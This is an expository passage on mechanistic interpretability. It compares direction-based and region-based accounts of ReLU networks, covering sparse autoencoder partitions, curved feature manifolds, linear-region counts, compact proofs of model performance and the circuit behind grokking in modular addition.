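If boundaries mark where a direction stops being valid, the predicted class in the scaling experiment should change as the scaled activation passes through dense boundaries. Black and colleagues instead found that boundary density peaked between the original activation and the origin, about halfway along for two images scaled at one layer. The peak also appeared when they started from random noise, but not in untrained networks. As they scaled the activation up, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the predicted class still changed many times. They concluded that boundaries seem to mark only the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

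Simple geometry explains part of this. Along a ray t·v from the origin, a neuron in the next layer has the total t·(w·v) + b, which can equal zero only once. Once the activation has crossed the boundaries near the origin, few remain. The class can also change without a crossing, because each class score inside a region is an affine function of t. If one class scores 5 + t and another scores 2 + 2t, the first wins at t = 1 by 6 to 4, and the second wins at t = 4 by 10 to 9, even though no neuron has switched. Inputs in the same region therefore share an affine map but can be assigned different classes.

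### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, raised several objections in a public discussion of the paper. One concerned layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream whenever a layer reads from it. Rescaling doesn't change a vector's direction, but it can move the vector into a different region. The scaling factor also depends on everything in the stream. Suppose two perpendicular features have strengths 3 and 4. The vector has length 5, so dividing by the length turns the 3 into 0.6. Adding an unrelated third feature of strength 12, perpendicular to both, increases the length to 13, and the 3 becomes 0.23 instead. Because unrelated features can alter magnitudes in this way, it would be hard for magnitudes to carry meaning, so Nanda expected training to favour meaningful directions.

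Lee Sharkey, who led the original work with Sid Black, thought this was reasonable. He replied that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful regions. For instance, if every boundary passed through the origin, the regions would be cones, which amount to sets of directions. He added that each layer is still nonlinear after normalisation, so an explanation would probably have to account for the nonlinearity somewhere. He didn't know whether the pressure towards directions was strong enough to let researchers ignore regions.

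Nanda answered that the direction account doesn't assume a linear network. Researchers interpret directions after a nonlinear step and use the circuit to explain how that step turns one set of meaningful directions into another. In the exclusive-or network, no direction in the input plane separates the two answers, but the direction (2, −6) in the hidden layer separates them across all three regions. Nanda also noted that every ReLU network has regions, even one with random weights, so their existence is no evidence that they are useful for interpretation.

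Nanda also questioned how much the clusters had shown. A model will naturally give similar inputs similar activation vectors, and clustering whole vectors tests little more than that. It would be much more surprising, and in his view strong evidence for regions, if the values along one polysemantic direction formed separate groups with different meanings. For example, a dog's nose might produce activations of around 2 and a metal pole activations of around 5. The experiment with matrix factorisation comes closest to such a test, but the directions it used turned out to have mostly one meaning each.

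Another reader asked how regions could help separate "a sunny day" from a set of photographs and combine it with a picture of a duck. If both are directions, one can add them. Sharkey conceded that clustering cannot do this. A cluster may have a single meaning at one level of description, such as "duck on a sunny day", and still combine several features. Clustering is equivalent to using a dictionary in which only one entry can be active at a time. He suggested looking for directions among activation patterns instead, but expected these directions to interact, so adding them would not always work.

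### Stable outputs in language models

Later work on transformers found boundaries that matter much more than a typical neuron's threshold. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations A and B that two prompts produce at the last token after the first layer. They replaced A with the mixture A + α(B − A), raised α from 0 to 1, and measured how much the model's output changed.

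Janiak and colleagues gradually moved a model's activations from those for one prompt to those for another. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then levelled off. Between two versions of a sentence, one ending in "a cloud of mist" and the other in "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. They infer that activation space contains "stable regions", within which small changes have little effect on the output. The jumps were nearly absent in models with random weights, grew sharper with training, and were sharper in larger models.

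A stable region is much larger than a region with a single affine map. In Qwen2-0.5B, a small model, hundreds or thousands of last-layer neurons were in different states at the two ends of a path along which the output typically jumped only once. This comparison covers only one layer and the ends of the path, so the path crossed at least that many boundaries. Most of them probably made little difference to the output. This supports Black and colleagues' decision to look for meaning in groups of regions, but it also means that a list of affine regions doesn't show which boundaries are important.

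It is less certain what the stable regions represent. Janiak and colleagues found that the pairs of passages with the gentlest transitions always ended in the same token, while those with the sharpest ended in different ones. Two unrelated passages that both end in "the" could therefore share a stable region. After only one layer, the last token may matter more than the passage's meaning. The flat stretches are also compatible with the direction account. In the pentagon example of superposition, any reading below 0.4 gives an output of zero, so disturbances below that threshold have no effect.

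### The partition inside a sparse autoencoder

Researchers usually treat the features of a sparse autoencoder as evidence that meaning lies in directions. But the autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer, so it has regions too. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that each type of autoencoder divides activation space differently, so each suits concepts arranged in a particular way. A JumpReLU encoder works like a ReLU encoder but with a higher threshold. TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. SpaDE, which the paper introduces, compares the activation with a set of prototypes.

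| Encoder | Where a feature is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | on one side of a hyperplane | ones that a hyperplane can separate from the rest |
| TopK | in a union of high-dimensional pyramids | ones separated by angle, all with the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | near a prototype | ones separated by distance |

Exclusive-or shows why the shape matters, because the inputs with answer 1 have sum s = 1, between the other inputs at 0 and 2. A ReLU feature that is active at s = 1 must also be active at 0 or 2, so it cannot isolate those inputs. SpaDE computes non-negative weights that add up to 1 from the squared distances to its prototypes. With prototypes at 0, 1 and 2 and a scale of 1, the weights are (0, 1, 0) at s = 1 and (0.2, 0.8, 0) at s = 0.8. The middle weight is zero at s = 0 and s = 2, so it isolates the inputs with answer 1.

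Hindupur and colleagues tested autoencoders on clusters of points in a plane, some of which no straight line could separate from the others. They scored features by F1, which combines the share of a concept's points that a feature detects with the share of its detections that are correct. ReLU and JumpReLU features reached the maximum score of 1 on a concept that a line could separate, but never exceeded 0.5 on one that no line could separate. SpaDE reached 1 on both. In another test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. SpaDE makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and it can split one concept into several. The features that an autoencoder finds depend partly on the partition its designers chose.

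*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) identifies the exact partition for TopK. It is a version of the power diagram in which each feature's encoder weights are a centre, and each region contains the inputs that share the same k nearest centres by the adjusted distance, instead of the same single nearest centre. With the five directions of the pentagon, no biases and k = 2, only the five pairs of neighbouring directions can be active, out of ten possible pairs. The regions are five wedges that meet at the origin, so in this case the partition depends only on direction, as in Sharkey's example of cones.

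Budd and colleagues also asked which piecewise-affine autoencoder would have the smallest error if it didn't have to reuse features across regions. The best one describes each point by the average of its region plus a few directions in which points vary within that region. It is more accurate than a sparse autoencoder, but each number in its code means something different in every region. A sparse autoencoder has a larger error because each feature must keep the same direction everywhere. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whether a model's own directions keep their meaning across activation space.

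### Describing an activation by its location and offset

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied a similar method to two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They fitted up to 32,000 overlapping clusters to 100 million activations, and gave each cluster an average and ten directions of its own. These clusters describe where activations lie, and a cluster need not correspond to a region with one affine map. An activation x becomes

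x ≈ m_k + W_k·z

where m_k is the average of cluster k, the columns of W_k are its ten directions, and z gives the activation's coordinates along them. In a cluster for film and book genres, moving towards m_k promoted words such as "thriller", "sitcom" and "fantasy", while one of the cluster's own directions promoted "detective" and "spy". This partly answers the objection that clusters have no parts, since the offset describes variation within the theme. A broad theme can also extend over several clusters. Of 670 clusters, 61% had at least one of their three nearest neighbours on the same theme.

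Shafran and colleagues then looked for the parts of a representation that control particular answers by altering selected averages and directions and checking whether the model's answer changed as intended. Their method beat sparse autoencoders on all eight combinations of model and task, but the best supervised method beat theirs on six. When they used only the cluster averages in Gemma-2-2B, accuracy stayed within about a point for the continent, language and country associated with an entity. It fell from 80% to 39% on multiple-choice questions, where the model has to keep track of the position of the right answer. The location of the activation was thus enough to control facts about an entity, but the position of the answer also depended on the offset within a cluster.

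They also judged 96% of their decomposition interpretable, weighted by the size of each part, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders. This comparison is less reliable because the standards differed. For the offsets, people judged whether nearby activations shared a concept, while for the autoencoders, a language model judged whether a feature's existing description fitted the text. *Through the LENS* (2026) extends the method to models that process both images and text.

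### Circles and curves

Some concepts don't fit the simplest form of either account. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) identifies circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions that require adding days or months. One direction with a strength cannot represent a circle, because Sunday has to be next to Monday. A plane can, if day d is at the point

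(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

When days are stored as points on a circle, adding a fixed number of days is a rotation, which is a linear map. Adding a number that varies with the question requires multiplying the coordinates of two angles, since cos(a + b) = cos a·cos b − sin a·sin b. The circle is a convenient way to store the day, but a circuit still has to do the addition.

Seven days arranged on a circle look much like the pentagon, in which five unrelated features share a plane, so a reader cannot tell from a diagram of the points whether they represent one circular feature or several features in superposition. If the feature is circular, neighbouring points should have neighbouring meanings, points between them should have intermediate meanings, and the model should compute with the angle. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell and Rubin-Delanchy, 2025)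 offers a theory of the first property, in which the angle between two representations reflects how far apart their values are along the curve.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a curve. A small group of features can span the space that contains the whole curve, with the same features active at every point. Alternatively, each feature can respond to one stretch of the curve, so that together the features tile it. Two coordinates locate a point on a circle, but feature activations cannot be negative, so a circle around the origin needs at least three features unless an offset shifts the circle.

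In Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two. Many partly redundant features covered each curve, far more than its dimensions required. For calendar years, some features responded to the last digit and others to the decade. As the researchers added features, the reconstruction approximated the curve in straight pieces. The autoencoder was designed to find directions, but it had produced something close to a partition of the curve. For the days of the week, a TopK autoencoder separated the days by angle, while a standard autoencoder separated them by straight boundaries.

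The curve detectors of InceptionV1 form a similar family, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes others like them in vision transformers. Each detector is easy to label, but it takes the whole family to represent orientation.

This also helps explain why changing a single feature often works poorly. Halfway along the straight line between two neighbouring days, the activation's distance from the centre is 90% of the circle's radius. Halfway between two days that are three apart, it is only 22%, close to the centre, where no day stands out. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations between the average positions of neighbouring values, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

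More recently, *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examined the days of the week using 32,799 passages that end in a weekday, and it casts doubt on the circle itself. Activations from ordinary text appear to fill the gaps between days. This could be because the model represents intermediate positions, or because the preceding text shifts all seven days together. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers kept each passage fixed and substituted every day in turn. They also found that the model's readout is more sensitive between the days than at them. They favour seven separate spokes over a continuous ring.

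The sensitivity result alone would not show whether meaning lies in regions or in directions. In a choice between two days, the probability of one is p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the difference between their scores. The slope of p with respect to g is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the days are equally likely and only about 0.02 when p is 0.98. Output probabilities can therefore change smoothly, as Bhalla and colleagues observed, and still change fastest between the days, even if the model moves steadily around a ring. Substituting days within a fixed passage is the better test, because it separates the effect of the day from that of the context.

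Counting may be a stronger case for curves than weekdays are, since every intermediate value has a clear meaning. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve, which a family of sparse features divides into overlapping stretches. Attention heads twist the curve to estimate how much room is left. The model then arranges its estimates so that a linear boundary separates "break" from "don't break". Gurnee and colleagues tested the mechanism by intervening on it and found character sequences that disrupt the count. They conclude that researchers need to combine features with geometry.

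*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) suggests that such a curve may be easy to see in the activations but still be only one of several sources of information that the model uses. Removing the helix for character counts from the fifth layer of a model had little effect within the usual range of line widths, although errors grew as lines got wider. Training a model to match an idealised helix left an average error of 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after training on the task directly.

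### Tests that could separate the accounts

Both accounts are consistent with compact clusters, denser boundaries between classes, flat outputs with sudden jumps, and features that tile a curve. A better test would hold fixed what matters under one account and vary what matters under the other.

| Test | If directions carry meaning | If regions carry meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same vector to activations in many different places | The effect is similar everywhere | The effect depends on the starting point |
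| Lengthen an activation within its normal range | The meaning stays the same and grows stronger | The meaning changes where boundaries are dense |
| Group a polysemantic neuron's activations by size alone | Each group contains a mixture of meanings | Different groups have different meanings |

Black and colleagues lengthened activation vectors, and their results count against a simple version of either account. Meanings changed, but often where boundaries were sparse, and much of the scaling went beyond the normal range. In a transformer, the experiment would have to change the activation after normalisation, since normalisation would undo any change in length made before it. Nanda asked for a test that groups activations by size.

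The most useful test would be to add the same vector to activations in many regions, because this would show whether a meaning can be moved from one context to another, as in the example of the duck and the sunny day. The directions that Shafran and colleagues found have clear effects in their own clusters. If the direction for "detective" and "spy" had the same effect on activations far from the genre cluster, it would be a global direction that clustering had merely helped to find. If it had no consistent effect there, a description of its meaning would have to include the region where it applies.

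## How long a complete description has to be

If the meaning of a direction changes from region to region, a complete account of a network has to list the regions. The list would be exact, but an exact description may not explain anything. A record of a network's output on every input, for example, is exact but gives no reason for any of the outputs. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, take two standards from research on human factors. An explanation should fit what happened, and people should find it satisfying, which depends largely on how short it is. An account with thousands of steps can fit what happened perfectly and still be too long to be useful.

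### Counting the regions

The 56 regions that ten lines can make in a plane are far fewer than the 2^10 = 1,024 on/off patterns that ten neurons might have. The formula for lines extends to any number of inputs. For a hidden layer of m neurons with d inputs, the maximum is

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j neurons out of m. The saving disappears once there are as many inputs as neurons. With ten neurons and ten inputs the sum comes to 1,024, so every pattern can occur. For small colour images, which have thousands of input values, a first layer of 1,000 neurons could make 2^1000 regions.

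Depth can increase the number much faster. Montúfar and colleagues showed in 2014 that the maximum grows exponentially with the number of layers, because a layer can fold its input so that later layers treat several parts of it alike. Two neurons are enough for one fold:

t(x) = relu(2x) − relu(4x − 2)

As x goes from 0 to 1, t rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying the same layer again gives two peaks and four straight pieces, and ten such layers give 1,024 pieces from 20 neurons. A single hidden layer of 20 neurons could produce at most 21 pieces. Listing the ten-layer network's regions would take 1,024 rules, but "fold the interval in half and stretch it back, ten times" also describes the network completely.

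Trained networks rarely fold their inputs so efficiently. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) showed that the average number of patterns in a randomly initialised network has an upper limit that depends on the number of neurons and inputs but not on depth. Gaines and Bi have since trained small networks to separate three clusters of points and counted every region in them. The table compares their averages for four inputs with the formula for a single layer.

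| Hidden layers of 16 neurons | Neurons in total | Regions counted | Maximum for one layer with as many neurons | Possible on/off patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 65,536 |
| 2 | 32 | 42,243 | 41,449 | 4.3 × 10^9 |
| 3 | 48 | 223,000 | 213,053 | 2.8 × 10^14 |
| 4 | 64 | 624,000 | 679,121 | 1.8 × 10^19 |

The deep networks have about as many regions as a single layer with the same total number of neurons, so depth made little difference to the count. Gaines and Bi estimate that about 76 boundary crossings are enough to get from any region of the four-layer network to any other, so a fairly short series of single-neuron changes connects any two of its 624,000 rules.

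The number of inputs matters much more. A fifth input raised the count for the four-layer network to about 5 million. For a network of 128 neurons that predicts house prices from eight inputs, Gaines and Bi stopped after 8 million regions. The single-layer formula would give a maximum of about 1.5 trillion.

The number of regions also depends on how the network was trained. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) trained networks with five layers of 64 neurons on the "two moons" data, points in two interlocking crescents. A classifier trained with labels had 9,232 regions. A self-supervised network, which learns without labels by giving altered copies of an example similar representations, had 4,354 regions if training also pushed different examples apart and 3,602 if it did not. A list with one rule per region would therefore have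 thousands of rules for any of these networks, even though a person could describe the two shapes in a sentence. Muthivhi and van Zyl suggest that pulling examples together merges regions and pushing them apart splits regions. They estimated the counts by recording the activation pattern at each point of a grid, which misses any region that falls between the points.

### Decision trees and other exact translations

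A network can also be written out exactly as a series of yes-or-no questions instead of a list of regions, as Aytekin shows in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022). For the exclusive-or network, the first question is whether the sum s = x1 + x2 exceeds 0.5. If it doesn't, the output is 0. If it does, the second question is whether s exceeds 1.5. The output is 8 − 4s if it does and 2s − 1 if it doesn't. In a deeper network, the inequality tested in a later question depends on the earlier answers, because a later neuron's boundary bends wherever an earlier neuron switches on or off.

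Following one input through the tree takes one question per neuron, but the whole tree has a branch for every region. The questions are also hard to interpret. An example tree in *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) sorts landscapes into seven kinds, such as swamp and savannah, using named attributes. In a tree made from an image classifier, each question would instead be whether a weighted sum of thousands of pixels exceeds some number.

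Preto and Finger (2025), in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, wrote an algorithm that produces the complete list of regions and rules. It goes through the on/off combinations layer by layer and uses linear programming to discard a combination as soon as no input can satisfy it. They tried it on 1,100 networks with random weights and inputs between 0 and 1. A network with five hidden layers of ten neurons produced the longest list, with 1,852 regions. Networks with the same 50 neurons in ten layers of five had at most 228 regions. Preto and Finger attribute the difference to layer width, but the wider networks also had ten inputs and the narrower ones five. They expect their method to have trouble with networks of realistic size.

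The rules can sometimes be combined without a list of regions. For the exclusive-or network,

y = min(max(0, 2s − 1), 8 − 4s)

gives the right output everywhere, because comparing the three values selects the right rule. Preto and Finger found that all but one of their 1,100 lists met the condition for a formula of this kind. Such a formula still contains all the affine rules, so it is no easier to read when there are thousands of them, but software can translate it into logic and check statements about the network automatically.

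### When exactness is worth the length

Safety checks are the best argument for accepting such long descriptions. Suppose someone needs a guarantee that the exclusive-or network never outputs more than 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. The network outputs 0 or 1 on all four binary inputs, so testing those inputs reveals no problem. But the middle rule, 2s − 1, gives 2 at s = 1.5, so the input (0.75, 0.75) is a counterexample. The same rules prove that the output never exceeds 2.

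Verification by regions applies this reasoning to a whole network. A program finds every region that the permitted inputs can reach, works out the possible outputs in each, and checks that none breaks the safety condition. Woods and colleagues write that a parallel algorithm published by Yang, Johnson and colleagues in 2021 can find all the regions of networks with thousands of neurons, but that most modern networks are at least ten times larger. The method works best for controllers of vehicles and other machines, because they tend to have few inputs.

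Woods and colleagues use regions to answer a user's questions about a single decision, so they need only the regions near one input. To explain why the network chose a class, their method takes the inequalities that define the input's region and adds the condition that this class has the highest score. It then removes every inequality that the others already imply.

Suppose the exclusive-or network answers 1 when y is above 0.5, and a user asks why (1, 0) got that answer. The region covers values of s between 0.5 and 1.5, and within it y = 2s − 1 is above 0.5 only when s exceeds 0.75. The explanation is then "because x1 + x2 is between 0.75 and 1.5". This is true, but the upper limit is misleading, because only the rule changes at 1.5 and the answer remains 1 until s reaches 1.875. An exact explanation of this kind can therefore include a condition that doesn't affect the decision.

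To explain why the network did not choose another class, the method first looks in the same region for inputs that the network assigns to that class. If there are none, it changes the activation pattern by one neuron, then by two, and so on, until it finds a region with such inputs. The explanation is the set of inequalities on which the two regions differ. In the worst case the search tries all 2^n patterns, but Woods and colleagues expect it to end quickly in practice. They present the method without experiments, so its practical limits are unknown.

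The length of these explanations depends heavily on the number of inputs. Gaines and Bi put the average number of neighbours per region at no more than 2d, where d is the number of inputs. A controller with four inputs therefore needs at most about eight inequalities per region on average. For a small colour image, the limit on the average is 6,144 inequalities, each with 3,072 weights, and regions that contain training data tend to have more neighbours than that. Woods and colleagues concede that such explanations are "arguably not very satisfying", and suggest training networks with more zero weights so that each inequality involves fewer inputs.

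### Proof length as a common measure

Researchers can also base a proof on a circuit, which lets them compare the two kinds of description. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) judges an explanation by the proof it allows, which must guarantee a minimum accuracy for a particular trained network. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but this takes the most computation and no understanding of the network. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes only one line. A good explanation should allow a proof of a bound close to the true accuracy, with much less computation than running every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for testing both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation, however researchers found it.

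Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, and the head copies the numbers it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
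|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation of attention and copying | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on simple sequences, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. Checking only the simple sequences makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

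The third proof uses the finding that attention hardly depends on the last number, so it can take the worst case for each part of the network separately. This can lose a lot of accuracy when the parts share a variable. Suppose one part contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y is either 0 or 10. The total is always 0, but the two separate minimums add up to −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average effect of the shared variable from one part to the other before taking the minimums, and this correction alone doubled the guarantee.

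The results support the idea that better explanations allow better proofs. Some of the proofs replace the table of attention scores with a single direction that represents the size of a number. For proofs of the same length, networks whose scores fitted that direction more closely tended to get higher guarantees. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) cites similar 2025 work by Wu and colleagues on networks that compute group operations, in which a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound without a longer proof.

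### An MLP that computes an integral

The transformers that find the largest number have no MLP, so they have no ReLU boundaries. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, therefore applied the same measure to a network with 512 ReLU neurons that adds two numbers from 0 to 58, modulo 59. Finding an input's region requires running the network on it, and there are only 59² = 3,481 possible inputs, so a list of regions would be no shorter than checking every answer.

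Earlier researchers had already described most of the network's method, which they called the "pizza" algorithm:

1. Place the inputs a and b on a circle at the angles ka and kb, where k is one of a few frequencies.
2. Average the two points. The average lies on the line through the centre at the angle k(a + b)/2, at a distance of |cos(k(a − b)/2)| from the centre.
3. Use the MLP to double the angle to k(a + b).
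4. Give each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), which is highest for the right answer.

They had confirmed the third step by running the MLP on every input, without explaining how it doubles an angle. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has its own phase φ, a position on the circle. Its output weights follow a wave with twice that phase. If u stands for k(a + b)/2, the neuron contributes relu(cos(u + φ))·cos(kc + 2φ), multiplied by a weight. The phases are spread fairly evenly round the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral over all phases from −π to π:

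∫ relu(cos(u + φ))·cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(k(a + b − c))

The right-hand side has the form of the score in step 4. No single neuron doubles the angle, but their sum does.

Each neuron acts like one of the rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. Its phase sets the rectangle's position, and its weight sets the width. When u and c are both 0, the exact integral is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced neurons with equal weights, one of them at phase 0, would give 0.785, and sixteen would give 0.693.

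This account leads to a short proof. The slope of the curve is never more than 2, so a rectangle of width w centred on its neuron's phase is wrong by at most w²/2. This limit is the same for every a, b and c. Adding these limits for all the neurons, with allowances for rectangles that are off centre and phases that don't double exactly, bounds the error on all 3,481 inputs at once.

| Frequency | Actual error, from checking every input | Proved limit on the error |
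|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

The percentages are relative to the average size of the integral, so any limit below 100% is better than assuming the integral is zero. The limits are still roughly 10 to 16 times the actual errors. The errors from overlaps and gaps between rectangles partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate the cancellation efficiently.

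The table's limits also cover only part of each neuron's output, the second term in relu(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The first term integrates to zero, and Yip and colleagues describe it separately because it is linear. For the whole ReLU, the limits are weaker, at about 81% to 131% of the average integral, so at one of the four frequencies the proof is worse than assuming zero. The calculation also leaves out the MLP's biases and the path that bypasses the MLP, so it doesn't guarantee that the network's answers are right.

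The integral also leaves out a weaker second frequency in the neurons, which is almost always twice the main one. When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is at the centre and has no angle to double, so the pizza algorithm gives every answer nearly the same score. The second frequency compensates for this, because it contributes most when the main signal vanishes. With it included, the plain formula cos(k(a + b − c)) accounts for 98% of the variation in the network's scores, while the pizza formula, which also multiplies by |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, accounts for 86%.

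The explanation carries over to many other networks. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points, and in 100 of them the main input and output frequencies matched for every neuron. The measured integration errors were below 0.1 for 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks. For that group, the median limit on the integration error was 47% of the average integral. Finding the explanation took a lot of mathematical work by hand, and Yip and colleagues write that the approach needs automated tools before it can be useful in practice.

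### Small errors that add up

Every approximate explanation leaves something out, and a proof has to cover the worst case for what is missing. Gross and colleagues met this problem in the attention scores, which come from multiplying four matrices. A single direction approximates the product well. Approximating each of the four matrices separately takes less computation, but the proof then has to allow for the most harmful way the four small errors could combine. This made the error limit orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy guarantee became useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

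The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* shows how the limit on the error grows from one layer to the next. If the error after one layer is at most ε, the next layer can magnify a difference by a factor of at most K, and the explanation of that layer adds an error of δ, then the error after that layer is at most K·ε + δ. With no initial error, and K = 2 and δ = 0.01 in every layer, the limit after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times the error that any one layer's explanation adds.

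In the same work, the researchers tried to avoid writing each proof by hand. They started from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs the activations of many layers from one set of features. A proof that treats the features one at a time is short, but a ReLU makes them interact. If two features contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron, its output is relu(1) = 1, whereas treating them separately gives relu(3) + relu(−2) = 3. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty on such interactions.

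In a small language model that writes children's stories, the penalty raised the largest feature's share of the input to a typical neuron from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. At one setting, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron in a middle layer preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. The bounds were informative for individual MLP layers, but the errors were too large for a useful guarantee about the whole model.

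In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) avoid worst-case limits by measuring how often an explanation fails on a random sample of inputs. They test each step both on its own and together with all the steps before it. Both tests are necessary because different steps can fail on different inputs. If 20 steps each fail on 5% of inputs, every input could make at least one step fail. Sampling takes little computation and gives a confidence interval for the failure rate, but it can miss rare inputs that a proof would have to cover.

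They applied these tests to a transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. Its early layers identify the clauses, and its later layers evaluate the formula under different assignments of true and false to the variables. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, so it is practical for the network to check cases. An accurate explanation of the network has to list cases because the network works by checking them.

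## Two explanations of delayed generalisation

Explaining how a finished network works does not explain how training produced it. Both accounts have also been applied to networks during training, and the most closely studied case is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but begins to generalise only much later. Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in small transformers trained on arithmetic and similar tasks. It is puzzling because a network that already gets all its training data right seems to have little left to learn from that data.

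In the circuit account, a general method grows slowly inside the network and eventually displaces the memorised answers. In the region account, the boundaries between regions move away from the data. Researchers on both sides have studied addition modulo a prime number, so their explanations can be compared on nearly the same network.

### A circuit for modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. There are 12,769 such problems, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon answered all of these correctly, but it did badly on the rest until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

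The finished network places numbers on circles, as the "pizza" network does, but it multiplies coordinates where the pizza algorithm averages points. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The steps are:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb), and into sin(w(a + b)) by the matching formula.
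3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.
4. The network adds up the scores for five key frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A single frequency would be unreliable. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 is off by (14 × 8)/113 = 112/113 of a full turn, so it scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

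Nanda and colleagues found this structure in the weights and activations. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency, and the five cosine scores together account for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. The ablations are stronger evidence because they test what the network relies on. Removing any key frequency from the output greatly increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. When the researchers removed from the MLP's activations the ten directions that carry the key sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

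### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues knew the final circuit, so they could look for it earlier in training. They used two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the circuit improves. Excluded loss is the training loss when only the key frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

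| Phase | Epochs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss both fall, so the network is fitting the data without the key frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while ordinary training and test loss stay flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly and the weights shrink sharply |

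The sudden improvement on unseen problems therefore comes after most of the circuit is in place. Until cleanup, the memorised answers presumably outweigh the circuit's output on problems outside the training set. Weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, seems to drive both later phases. The weights shrank gradually during circuit formation, and the networks never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularisation. With enough training data, the networks generalised without delay.

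Researchers can calculate these measures only after training, because the calculation requires the finished network's frequencies. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the transition will happen.

### Circuit efficiency

It is still unclear from these phases why training should replace one circuit with another when both fit the data. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, answer with the two parts of the quantity that training minimises:

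total loss = prediction loss + α·(sum of squared weights)/2

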